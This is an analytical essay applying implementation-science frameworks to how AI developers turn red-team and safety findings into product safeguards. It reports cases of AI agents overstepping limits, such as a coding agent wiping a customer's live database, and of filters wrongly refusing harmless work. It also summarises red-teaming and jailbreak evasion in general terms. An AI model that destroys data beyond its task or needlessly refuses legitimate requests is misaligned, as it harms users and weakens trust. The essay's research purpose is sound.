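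*Implementation outcomes of evidence-based quality improvement for depression* states RE-AIM's one prediction, that an intervention improves the health of a population only if it does well on all five measures. This is close to true by definition, because a treatment cannot help a clinic's patients if the clinic doesn't adopt it. RE-AIM is much weaker at forecasting how well an intervention will do on each measure. Glasgow and colleagues acknowledge that quantitative measures alone have not strongly predicted reach, adoption, implementation or maintenance. Reviews of RE-AIM's use found that studies report adoption and maintenance far less often than the other measures, and often confuse adoption with reach.

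### Normalization Process Theory: four kinds of work

May, Mair and colleagues (2009), in *Development of a theory of implementation and integration*, set out to explain a particular disappointment. Health services had widely adopted telemedicine systems, clinicians often liked them, and governments backed them with money, yet the systems did not become part of ordinary care. Adoption and good will were evidently not enough, so the theory concentrates on what people do rather than what they believe. It identifies four kinds of work, which *Implementation of a text-messaging intervention for adolescents who self-harm (TeenTEXT)* puts as plain questions:

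- Coherence: do people understand what the practice is for and how it differs from what they already do?
- Cognitive participation: will they commit time and thought to it?
- Collective action: who has to do what, and how does this fit with their other work?
- Reflexive monitoring: are they convinced that it helps, and do they need to adjust it?

According to *A theory-based analysis of the implementation of online asynchronous telemedicine platforms*, the theory predicts that a practice becomes routine only if people do all four, and that it lapses if they stop. A practice that became routine although nobody understood its purpose, for example, would be evidence against the theory.

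Few studies have tried to falsify Normalization Process Theory. May and colleagues said in 2009 that their own trials of the theory were meant to show that it was fit for testing, not to falsify it. A 2018 review by May, Cummings and colleagues, *Using Normalization Process Theory in feasibility studies and process evaluations*, covered 108 studies, of which 94 used only qualitative methods such as interviews. Only 26 were controlled studies, mainly treatment trials in which researchers used the theory to interpret what happened, usually through interviews and similar methods. About 10% of the papers criticised the theory, mostly for its terminology. The reviewers included the theory's developers, although none of them extracted data from their own papers. The studies support using the theory to describe why a project went well or badly, but provide much less evidence about whether it can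 predict the result.

### A companion chatbot, domain by domain

An invented case shows what CFIR would add for an AI developer. Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot, which people talk to as they would to a friend. Its red team finds that when a user mentions suicide in the first few messages, the chatbot answers poorly in 2 of 100 test conversations. When the mention comes after 200 messages, it answers poorly in 30 of 100. In these later poor answers, the chatbot stays warm and in character but no longer suggests a crisis line or another person to talk to.

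CFIR does not apply yet, because it is designed for studying how an innovation comes into use, not for developing one (Reardon, Damschroder and colleagues, 2025, *The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) User Guide*). Medicine usually has a tested treatment before implementation begins, but a red team may have found only a fault, so the company first needs a fix. Suppose it chooses a second, smaller model that reads each message along with a summary of the conversation, and replaces the chatbot's answer when it detects a crisis. The company also needs to define success, for example as having this safeguard run on every conversation longer than 50 messages within eight weeks.

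In the innovation domain, the evidence that the safeguard works comes from conversations written by testers, and real users may express distress less directly. Running a second model on every message also costs money. But the company can try the safeguard on 1% of conversations and switch it off within minutes if something goes wrong, which few hospitals could do with a new procedure.

The outer setting could help or hinder the team. News coverage of a similar failure elsewhere would help the team get attention. But if rival chatbots never interrupt a conversation, managers may worry about losing users to them. If the company already had a relationship with a crisis charity, the charity could help write the replacement answers.

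The inner setting probably contains the most barriers. The red team records its findings in a system that the product team seldom opens. The company's release tests consist of single questions and take minutes, so a test that needs 200 messages does not fit. The engineers who would build the safeguard are due to launch a voice feature the same month. The company rewards product managers for the time users spend in the app, so they have reason to dislike a safeguard that interrupts the longest conversations.

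In the individuals domain, authority matters as well as skill and desire. An engineer may want to build the safeguard and know how, but have no permission to delay the voice feature, so somebody more senior has to decide. This domain also shows where CFIR fits AI companies badly. In a hospital, a large part of the work is training and persuading the nurses who might deliver a new practice. Here software delivers it, which removes the need to persuade the people delivering it. Users are another gap, because Reardon and colleagues advise collecting CFIR data from people with influence over implementation, which usually excludes the recipients. A company that followed this advice would need a separate study to learn how users feel when a companion they trust suddenly gives impersonal answers.

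The process domain covers how the company carries out the change. A sensible team would include a red teamer, a product engineer and a clinician, and would start with a small trial. If the safeguard kept interrupting grieving users during the trial, the team would adjust it before extending it to more people.

Damschroder and colleagues distinguish the innovation, which continues, from the activities that introduce it, which end. Here the innovations are the safeguard and the practice of testing long conversations before every release, without which nobody would notice if the safeguard stopped working. Normalization Process Theory fits the testing practice much better than the safeguard, because people have to keep doing the tests. Engineers have to understand why a short test is no substitute, agree to spend hours on the long one, divide up the work, and review whether it still finds anything.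 If one of these is missing, the theory predicts that the test will stay on a checklist for a while and then lapse.

### Which barrier matters most

The CFIR analysis of the chatbot identified about ten plausible barriers but gave no way to tell which to remove first. This is a serious objection to the framework, because a manager with only two engineers to spare needs to know where to assign them. CFIR has 67 constructs and subconstructs, so a researcher can find a label for almost any failure after it has happened. Damschroder and colleagues list the relationships between constructs, and between constructs and outcomes, as work still to be done. In their survey, 59% of users called CFIR suitable for identifying and prioritising barriers, but the question combined the two tasks, so the figure doesn't show how many found it suitable for prioritising.

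Reardon and colleagues reply that researchers have to rank the constructs by comparing settings. Researchers rate each construct in each setting from −2 (a strong barrier) to +2 (a strong help), then look for "difference-makers", the constructs whose ratings differ between settings that succeeded and settings that failed. A barrier that is equally strong in every setting cannot explain why some settings did better.

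Three examples come from the health service for American military veterans. In a weight-management programme, the ratings for whether staff saw the programme as better than the alternatives were −2, +1, +1, +2 and +2, and seemed to differ between facilities with lower and higher implementation. In a telephone coaching programme, success was correlated with having enthusiastic and capable leaders (*r* = 0.65) and with engaging doctors and other staff effectively (*r* = 0.66). The third study, of projects to improve access to care, looked for combinations of factors. Projects were at least partly implemented when they had either engagement from national leaders or commitment from local ones. A lack of local commitment therefore mattered only where national leaders were not involved, which a simple ranking of barriers would not show.

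The reply is good in principle, but the examples are small. A correlation of 0.65 with the reported *p*-value of 0.03 implies about 11 sites. If researchers rate 40 constructs, about two will look significant at the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. Raters who know which sites succeeded may also remember better leadership there. A difference-maker found this way is a reasonable guess about what to try next.

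An AI developer could adapt the method to its own past findings. It might take 12 that became safeguards and 12 that stalled, and ask two people who don't know the outcomes to rate each one from documents written at the time. If both groups had competed with product launches equally often, busy schedules would not explain the difference. If nearly all the successful findings had a named owner and few of the others did, ownership would be a good factor to test first. But the company might have named owners only for findings it already meant to fix, so it would need to assign owners to some findings it was less inclined to fix and see whether those became safeguards too.

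### Multiplying the losses

RE-AIM's measures can also be multiplied into a single score. *Evaluating the impact of health promotion programs* (Glasgow, Klesges and colleagues, 2006) does this for two hypothetical programmes to help people stop smoking. After adjustments for side effects and for differences between groups, the telephone programme scores 0.75 for reach and 0.04 for effectiveness, and the intensive group programme scores 0.13 and 0.60. Multiplying reach by effectiveness gives 0.03 for the telephone programme and 0.078 for the group programme, so the group programme looks more than twice as good. But health services would find telephone calls much easier to adopt and deliver, so the telephone programme scores 0.22 for adoption and implementation combined, compared with 0.04 for the group programme. Multiplying all the scores together gives about 0.0066 for the telephone programme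 and 0.0031 for the group programme, which reverses the order.

The same approach works for the chatbot. Suppose that the safeguard covers 80% of the conversations that need it, works in 70% of those, and has a 90% chance of surviving an update to the model. The expected protection after one update, as a share of what the company intended, is

$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.504$$

or about 50%. A company that reported only the 70% would be overstating the protection considerably.

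The loss from the last factor compounds with each update. If each update has the same 90% chance of leaving the safeguard intact, and nobody notices or repairs a loss, the expected protection after $n$ updates is $0.56 \times 0.9^n$. It falls to about 30% after six updates and 16% after twelve. Over a single update, the company would gain most by making the safeguard work every time, which would raise protection from 50% to 72%. Over twelve updates, it would gain most by making sure the safeguard survives, which would raise protection from 16% to 56%. A test that the company reruns before each release could achieve much of this second gain without improving the safeguard itself.

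The coverage figure can also be misleading, because a safeguard that covers 80% of all traffic may cover a smaller share of crises. If it is missing from voice calls, and people in distress prefer to talk aloud, it might cover only half of crisis conversations. Expected protection after one update would then be about 32%.

Glasgow and colleagues call their indices speculative, and accept that nobody can prove multiplying the scores is better than adding or weighting them. Multiplication has a clear meaning for the chatbot, because each figure is a share of what the previous one left. It makes less sense when the figures measure different kinds of thing. *Operational demonstration and process evaluation of non-pneumatic anti-shock garment (NASG) introduction*, a study of an emergency garment in Zambian hospitals and clinics, multiplied all five RE-AIM measures into one impact score. The inputs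 included the share of facilities that used the garment (88%), the share of staff who supported introducing it (97%) and the average mark in a test after training (79%). The product is not a share of anything, although it may still be useful for comparing projects.

Another risk is counting the same loss twice. When long-term results are available, Glasgow and colleagues replace the effectiveness score with them rather than multiplying by both. The chatbot calculation avoids this problem only if testers measured the 70% before the update, because a later measurement would already include any damage the update had done.

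### Where AI companies differ from hospitals

A chatbot company can update its product for every user at once, so implementation science's advice on persuading large numbers of staff is less useful to it, and the decisions of a few managers matter more. A single bad decision can also remove a safeguard for every user on the same day, whereas a hospital that drops a good practice affects only its own patients.

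Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, which makes comparison harder. Reardon and colleagues find ratings most useful with at least three settings, and statistical methods need many more. The companies also differ in so many ways that comparing them could support almost any explanation. Comparing product teams inside one company is more promising, and CFIR allows this because users can define the inner setting as a single team.

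AI products also change faster than the frameworks assume. RE-AIM by default tests maintenance at six months, a cutoff its developers called somewhat arbitrary, and an AI company may have replaced the model by then. Measuring maintenance in releases would be more informative than measuring it in months.

Some users try to defeat safeguards. Medicine has a partial parallel in antibiotic resistance, but most diseases do not adapt to a new guideline. How much this difference matters depends on the finding. Few people in a crisis are trying to trick a companion chatbot, although some may learn which words trigger the scripted answer and avoid them. Attackers start trying to get around a jailbreak fix as soon as it ships, so assuming a fixed effectiveness of 70% would be too optimistic.

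The most troubling difference is that the company selling an AI product often produces the evidence for its safety. Drug companies run their own trials too, but a regulator examines the results before the drug goes on sale. Under CFIR, the adopter judges how credible an innovation's source is, which works when a hospital is considering someone else's treatment. When one company invents the safeguard, tests it and decides whether to use it, its staff may trust the source completely even though the evidence is weak. Reardon and colleagues recommend an objective measure of implementation, assessed by an outside evaluator, and this advice applies to AI companies as well.

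### What they have in common

In both fields, good practices have to fit local conditions. Glasgow and colleagues describe a hospital programme that was highly effective at helping patients stop smoking when a trained counsellor delivered it, but ineffective when respiratory therapists did. A crisis response that works in a general-purpose chatbot could similarly fail in a companion app, where the user expects a particular personality, or in a country where the suggested telephone number does not work.

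Both also have more good ideas than they have staff to carry out. A clinic may agree that a new screening test is worthwhile and still have no nurse free to do it. The chatbot company's engineers are similarly short of time when the safeguard and the voice feature are due in the same month. CFIR describes both situations in terms of relative priority and available resources, and those terms fit the AI company as well as they fit the clinic.

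New practices can fade in both clinics and AI companies. In one study of primary care, clinics that introduced a computer-based lifestyle tool with theory-based training and support did better at first than clinics that did not, but the advantage shrank over 24 months. Fading is not inevitable, though. In a depression programme, 10 of 11 sites kept the programme going after the research funding ended. An AI safeguard can become less effective because a new model behaves differently, even if staff put in as much effort as before. Testing of the safeguard can also lapse for the same reasons as a practice in a clinic, such as a change of staff or a busy month.

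AI companies therefore differ from health care mainly in their software and its market, but resemble it in the people who decide what to do with a finding. Health care frameworks should be more useful for studying why a company did not act on a finding than for estimating how long a filter will stay effective.

### Businesses that build on another company's model

Many AI products come from downstream developers, businesses that take a model they did not train and add their own instructions, data and interface. These businesses resemble scattered hospitals more than the large AI developers do, because there are many of them, their resources differ, and each has to decide for itself whether to adopt a safeguard.

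The companion chatbot could easily be such a product. If the model's developer improves its behaviour in long conversations, the business benefits only when it moves to the new version. It may delay because the new version changes the personality that its users like. Its own instructions may also undo the improvement, for example by telling the model never to break character. RE-AIM's other two measures now matter. Suppose that 40% of equally busy businesses adopt the improved model, and 75% of those set it up so that the safeguard works as intended. The earlier 50% becomes

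$$0.504 \times 0.4 \times 0.75 \approx 0.15$$

so the safeguard provides about 15% of the intended protection across all the products built on the model.

The comparison with hospitals is closest for a business that downloads a copy of a model, because the developer can't change that copy. When a business uses a model on the developer's servers, the developer can add a filter or withdraw the old version, which gives it more power over its customers than the inventor of a treatment has over hospitals.

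For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues interviewed 16 people who build software on existing models, surveyed 86 and analysed 874 reported AI incidents. The developers were generally well aware that AI components can fail, but they often took inadequate precautions, especially when preparing a project and choosing a model. The main difficulty they reported was a lack of concrete guidance from policies and regulations. They also lacked standard tests and often had to work with poor documentation. Gao and colleagues recommend better documentation from the companies that supply models and a practical checklist for those that use them.

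If this is right, telling downstream developers that models can be dangerous will achieve little, because they already know. In CFIR's terms, the barrier is access to usable knowledge, and a supplier could reduce it by stating which failures it has found, which version fixes them and how a customer can check. However, the study is limited as evidence about uptake because it relies largely on developers' own accounts, leaves out strictly safety-critical fields, and did not measure how many businesses acted on any particular finding.

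Downstream developers could also supply the comparisons that CFIR needs. A researcher could take 30 companion apps built on the same model and hold the same long test conversations with each. Differences in the results would come mostly from what the businesses had done with the model, and the researcher would not have to rely on companies' own accounts of how their products behave. Interviews could then show whether the businesses with safer apps had more staff, better information or a manager who cared about the problem. But businesses would have to agree to the interviews, and those with the worst results would have the most reason to refuse.

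## When a finding is good enough to act on

Implementation frameworks are meant for practices that already deserve adoption, and many safety findings have not reached that point. A developer has good reason to change a product when five conditions hold:

1. Other people can reproduce the fault.
2. The fault occurs in the product as deployed, with its existing safeguards running.
3. It affects real users or the people around them.
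4. The developer can rank it against other faults.
5. There is a fix, and the developer knows its side effects.

A finding that meets only some of these conditions may still be important, though often only the developer can supply what is missing.

### The conditions applied to agent failures

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested public reports of AI agents causing harm by rebuilding 96 incidents as 108 offline simulations. Nearly every simulation had a control version that lacked only the suspected cause. One simulation copied a 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. In the simulation, the routine tests that an agent runs to check its work use the live database, and in the control they use a temporary one. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions, but in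 none of the 15 control sessions. A developer can learn from this comparison what to change, not just that something can go wrong.

The harm recurred in 89% of the simulations, but that figure counts any simulation in which even one session went wrong, and it includes results from older models and from simulations that the researchers had adjusted. In the main round of tests, the five current models reproduced the harm in 57 of the 108 simulations. Some simulations failed to reproduce it because the original reports were incomplete. Eleven needed a product detail that the report had left out, such as whether the chat window automatically loads images in an answer. Eight of those eleven reproduced the harm once the researchers added the missing details.

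A fault in a simulation may not occur in the product. Wang and colleagues therefore ran ten of the simulated incidents in two coding products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. In one incident, an agent had copied placeholders, the empty stand-ins for files stored online, and then deleted the originals. Both products repeated this mistake in all three sessions. Neither product did any harm in the other nine incidents, and both asked for permission first in the Replit case. The placeholder fault clearly deserves a fix. The clean results are weaker evidence, because a fault that occurs in one session out of four has about a 42% chance of not appearing in three sessions.

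The same study suggests that researchers and users run into different problems. Of 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, 76 were prompt injection. Of 72 incidents that harmed someone, two were prompt injection and 62 involved no attacker. The agent typically did what its user asked but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test that used live data. Prompt injection could still become common, and victims may not notice a successful attack. But a developer that set priorities by counting research papers would neglect the faults that caused most of the reported harm.

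Ranking faults requires an estimate of how often each occurs and how much harm it does. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate or toxic language. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, such requests made up 0.05% and 0.14% of the total. The estimated rates of failure are then

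$$0.022 \times 0.0005 \approx 11 \text{ per million}$$

for self-harm and

$$0.049 \times 0.0014 \approx 69 \text{ per million}$$

for hate. The hate failures are about six times as frequent, but the developer should still start with self-harm if a bad answer there does more than six times as much damage, which seems likely. Published tests give little help with that judgement. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are public evaluations with a shared set of questions and a scoring rule. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels they used.

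Red-team results can be even harder to rank. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that much red teaming is an "existence proof", which shows that a failure is possible but not how likely it is. If one team reports that 40% of its attacks succeeded and another reports 10%, the first team may have chosen easier targets or counted success more loosely.

Whether a fix is worth adopting can depend on its side effects. In the agent simulations, making a simulated user confirm risky actions prevented all the harm, but one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna, finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence. Another defence, which tracked where the agent's data had come from, also prevented all the harm in the standard tests and let the agent finish most tasks. The tasks differed between defences, so the completion rates are only roughly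 comparable. Still, a team that measured only harm would have had no reason to prefer one defence to the other.

### Why companies set public benchmarks aside

Public benchmarks often fail to meet several of these conditions, and product developers know it. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in research, product development or policy, or had decided against using them. The interviewees found benchmarks helpful for comparing models. A very bad score could end a project, but a good score was seldom enough to qualify a model for release. One software developer had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark.

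The main complaint was that the tests did not resemble real use. A researcher working on medical AI said multiple-choice questions did not reflect how models perform in a clinic. A scientist who tested safety features said public benchmarks did not suit his company because the company defined safety by its own policy. Some teams wrote their own tests, and others checked answers by hand.

The review by Yu and colleagues supports the complaint. It found that 81% of safety benchmarks covered only risks their designers had defined in advance, and 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates. In 68%, each test was a single message and reply. Such a test would miss the fault in the companion chatbot described earlier, which handled a mention of suicide badly only after 200 messages.

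Benchmark developers often don't know whether anyone uses their work. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. One had put his benchmark on a public website and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether any model developer had adopted it. Those who worked in industry did not use published benchmarks to evaluate their companies' systems. They relied on internal red teaming, records of real conversations and user feedback, which they could keep up to date.

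Only one of the five interviewees regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that any published question would soon end up in developers' training data, so he gave each set of questions an expiry date. The others had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. One said he had meant to maintain his but lost the incentive when he heard nothing about its use. If this is common, benchmarks that nobody seems to use go out of date, which gives companies a better reason to ignore them. Five interviews, mostly with people the researchers reached through their own networks, cannot show how common it is. The more modest claim that product teams distrust public benchmarks is better supported, since Hardy and colleagues found the same thing in a separate group.

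A low benchmark score from outside researchers therefore usually starts an investigation, which the company has to staff itself.

Little published research covers AI products in use. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The companies' safety papers increasingly focused on adjusting models' behaviour and testing models before release. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, although products depend heavily on both.

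Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for high-risk subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. About 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' covered any of these subjects. Strauss and colleagues attribute the neglect partly to commercial incentives, since a company has little to gain from publishing evidence that its product does harm. That is plausible, but the universities had no product to protect and did only slightly better. Lack of access may explain more of the universities' low share, because companies hold the records of how people use their products.

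The study measures what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. It left out system cards and could not count the internal monitoring that Li and colleagues' interviewees described. Companies may know a good deal about harm in deployed products, but outside researchers studying real use can learn little of it from published papers.

### What could the person have done without the model?

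A red team that gets dangerous instructions out of a chatbot has shown that its safeguards failed. It has not shown that the instructions would help anyone do harm, because the same information may be in a textbook or on the first page of a web search. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, observe that red-team reports rarely say what a motivated person could have achieved with ordinary tools. They propose measuring "uplift", the ratio

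$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people without it}}$$

where the people without the model can still use search engines and other common resources. A ratio of 1 means that the model adds nothing. They also recommend testing the model alone, to see whether people contribute anything or merely pass on its answers.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them the best models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed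 the core sequence, an uplift ratio of 0.79, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with the models still got further through most of the procedures. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.42-fold uplift on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect, but it makes a very large effect unlikely. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of an effect that would matter for safety, and the trial is reasonably good evidence that mid-2025 models did not help novices that much.

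Computer-based tests had suggested a much larger effect. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that on tasks that needed no laboratory work, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A developer that treated either result as a measure of danger would probably have overestimated the risk from novices at the time.

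Even a good estimate of uplift does not directly measure risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. A would-be attacker also needs materials, money and the intention to kill, and a chatbot's laboratory advice does not supply these.

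The trial's reassuring result is already out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given them wrong advice. A 2026 model gave correct advice where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong materials and method. Lack of practical skill was therefore not the only thing holding the novices back, and Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on it for protection. The participants also used models with the filters against biological misuse switched off, so the trial doesn't measure how well those filters work or show that they are unnecessary.

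The missing comparison is much less of a problem for harms that a product causes directly. When an agent deletes a database it should have left alone, the failure is clear without a trial comparing the agent with search engines.

### Harms that English-language tests miss

Developers can also have too little evidence because nobody tested the conditions in which a model fails. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, harmful requests from an established benchmark. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English, so testing only in English would have missed the 35 unsafe answers it gave to 375 requests (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog.

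The size of the gap is uncertain. A machine translated the requests and another model judged the answers, so some of the 35 may be errors. The 375 requests are also the same 75 in five languages, so they are less informative than 375 different ones. But each language produced at least five unsafe answers, so the gap is unlikely to be pure chance. Microsoft's red team found that refusals carried over well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, but left open whether they would carry over to languages with less training text. This result is relevant to that question because models generally see less training text in Swahili or Yoruba.

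Gaikwad argues that more automated testing cannot close such gaps by itself. An automated attacker searches a list of harms faster than a person can, but it does not detect harms missing from the list. People who know another language or country are more likely to see what is missing. Incident reports are of limited help because the main databases draw mostly on English-language news.

Instructions to red teams can create similar gaps. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that the type of risk named in the instructions affected the results about as much as the choice of model did. If a red team finds little wrong in an area its instructions never mentioned, the developer has learned almost nothing about that area. A report of "no problems found" is useful only with a list of the languages, harms and kinds of use the testers covered.

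### When a developer is right not to act

A few findings should never become safeguards because they are false. Wang and colleagues checked 253 reports of agent incidents against more detailed sources, corrected 76, and found that 2 conflicted with their sources. In one of the two, according to a headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. A safeguard built in response to that headline would have cost money and protected nobody. In addition, 12 simulations of reported incidents never reproduced the harm on any model. Most of the reports behind those simulations leave out what led up to the failure, so they remain unconfirmed rather than refuted. A developer can reasonably ask for more detail before assigning engineers to fix a fault they can't reproduce.

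Other findings are true but would lead to a fix that does more harm than good. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 seeks dangerous help. A filter stops 90% of those conversations but wrongly refuses 0.38% of the rest, which matches the increase in refusals that Anthropic measured for its first constitutional classifiers. In a million conversations, the filter stops 90 dangerous ones and refuses about 3,800 harmless ones, or about 42 for each dangerous one stopped. That many wrong refusals may be acceptable if the filter prevents help with biological weapons, but far too many if it prevents rude jokes. The people refused may include nurses asking about overdoses, security staff trying to understand an attack, and safety researchers. When Wang and colleagues tried to test Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 of the simulations, so they could not find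 out how the model would have behaved.

A finding may also become obsolete before anyone can act on it. The five current models did no harm in 51 simulations in the main tests, but older or weaker models did harm in 23 of those. These are real mistakes that newer models no longer make. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also avoided the placeholder deletion mistake that earlier models had made. A filter against that mistake would add cost and complexity to a model that doesn't need it. However, a fault is obsolete only when the affected model is out of use, and businesses that build on other companies' models may keep an old version for years.

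Acting on a finding too early can cause serious harm, as it did in medicine. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in 1989 a large American trial found that patients taking either of two such drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo. Doctors had relied on the drugs' effect on heartbeats without knowing their effect on survival. A safety team can make the same mistake if it trains a model to score well on a benchmark without checking what happens to users.

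Rules meant to protect people can also cause hidden harm. Gaikwad describes how, from 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials. As a result, doctors later prescribed drugs to women based on doses and side effects studied mostly in men. The agency eventually reversed the policy, but while it was in force, it prevented researchers from collecting the data that would have revealed this harm. An overcautious filter on a model can similarly stop researchers from finding out whether it is still necessary.

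These cases are strong reasons to test a safeguard before adopting it and to remove one that does not work. A company that acted on every finding would ship many useless safeguards and a few harmful ones.

### The cost of waiting for certainty

Requiring strong evidence for every safeguard is a problem when harms are rare and severe, because that evidence may be impossible to get in time. To be 95% confident that a harm occurs in no more than a share $r$ of conversations, a developer needs about $3/r$ tests in which the harm never appears. That means 300 tests for a rate of one in a hundred and three million for a rate of one in a million, and the tests also have to resemble real use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied a similar calculation to eight sets of evaluations and found them large enough for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too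 small for rare, catastrophic ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is low.

Waiting for stronger evidence can also harm people. Pulse oximeters, the clips that measure oxygen in the blood, are less accurate on dark skin. Gaikwad notes that researchers had documented the effect by 2005 but that no fix followed. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. The early evidence was good enough to justify at least a warning to doctors, which would have cost little.

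How much evidence a developer needs should therefore depend on what is at stake. Let $p$ be the probability that the fault is real and the fix works, $B$ the harm the fix would then prevent, and $C$ the cost of the fix, including needless refusals. Acting is worthwhile on average when

$$p > \frac{C}{B}$$

If a fix would prevent 50 times as much harm as it costs, a 2% chance that it will do so is enough to act on. If it would prevent only twice as much, the developer should wait until the chance is at least 50%. Vaccaro and colleagues reason similarly about experiments on dangerous uses of AI. Because they consider missing a real danger worse than raising a false alarm, they want these experiments to be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter.

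This rule is easy to abuse. Nobody can measure $B$ for an event that has never happened, so anyone can justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough catastrophe. The estimate of $p$ therefore has to rest on evidence, such as a reproduced failure or a trial showing that people with the model get further than people without it. The burden of a restriction deserves as much scrutiny as the danger, because the people who bear it are often not the ones who decide.

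The developer can reduce the harm of being wrong by choosing measures that are easy to undo, such as filters and limited releases. Anthropic ran a new classifier for a month without letting it affect users, which was an easy way to count needless refusals in advance. A company that cannot wait a month can switch the filter on at once, provided testers can still work without it and the company decides beforehand what rate of wrong refusals, or what test result on the next model, would make it switch the filter off.

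## Barriers between testers and product teams

Even a finding good enough to act on can fail to change a product, because testers usually have to persuade a separate product team that has its own deadlines and budget.

Most research on the relationship between testers and product teams belongs to the study of "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar concerns. Deng, Balayn and colleagues reviewed 161 such studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026). They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases by keyword, and followed citations in both directions until they found no new relevant papers. They included only peer-reviewed papers that drew on interviews, surveys or similar contact with people who work on AI in industry. The papers date from 2019 to August 2025.

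Interviews were the main method in this research, used in 106 of the papers with an average of 27 people each, or roughly 2,900 interviews in total. Three papers used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review is therefore good evidence of what practitioners think gets in their way, but much weaker evidence of what removing those obstacles would do. Interviewees often blame a lack of staff when their work has no effect. But a company that cares little about safety would probably both understaff the work and ignore its results, in which case extra staff would not help much.

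Researchers have mostly interviewed engineers, responsible AI specialists and user researchers. They have spoken much less to the product managers, lawyers and executives who turn findings down, so the interviews include little about their reasons.

### What has improved

Developers have become more aware of issues such as fairness and explainability. Between 2019 and 2022, studies often found developers who had never thought of these issues as relevant to their work. Later studies describe people who know about them and can explain why they matter. The most convincing comparison comes from a researcher who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners reported a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Comparisons between surveys of different people are less reliable, because the later surveys may have reached more people who already cared.

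Responsible AI has become a profession. In the early studies, companies mostly tested for bias after a public embarrassment or because one employee pressed for it, and some developers discovered biases by chance. Studies since 2023 describe specialists with defined duties, in-house test procedures and internal databases of failures that users have reported. Good documentation now counts towards some practitioners' performance targets. Many people interviewed before 2022 had never heard of the free software toolkits for measuring bias or explaining a model's output. More recent interviewees often use these toolkits and adapt them to their own products.

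It is unclear how much of this applies to the companies that build the leading chatbots. Most of the studies looked at older, predictive AI, and Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Only nine of the papers included participants from Asia.

### Too little time, training and help that fits the job

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners lacked the expertise or training for responsible AI work, and more than 120 report that companies gave this work less priority than the rest of AI development. These figures count papers, and a paper can be based on only a dozen interviews, so they do not mean that three-quarters of companies have these problems. But the same complaints recur across six years, many employers and several research methods, so they are unlikely to come from only a few disgruntled teams.

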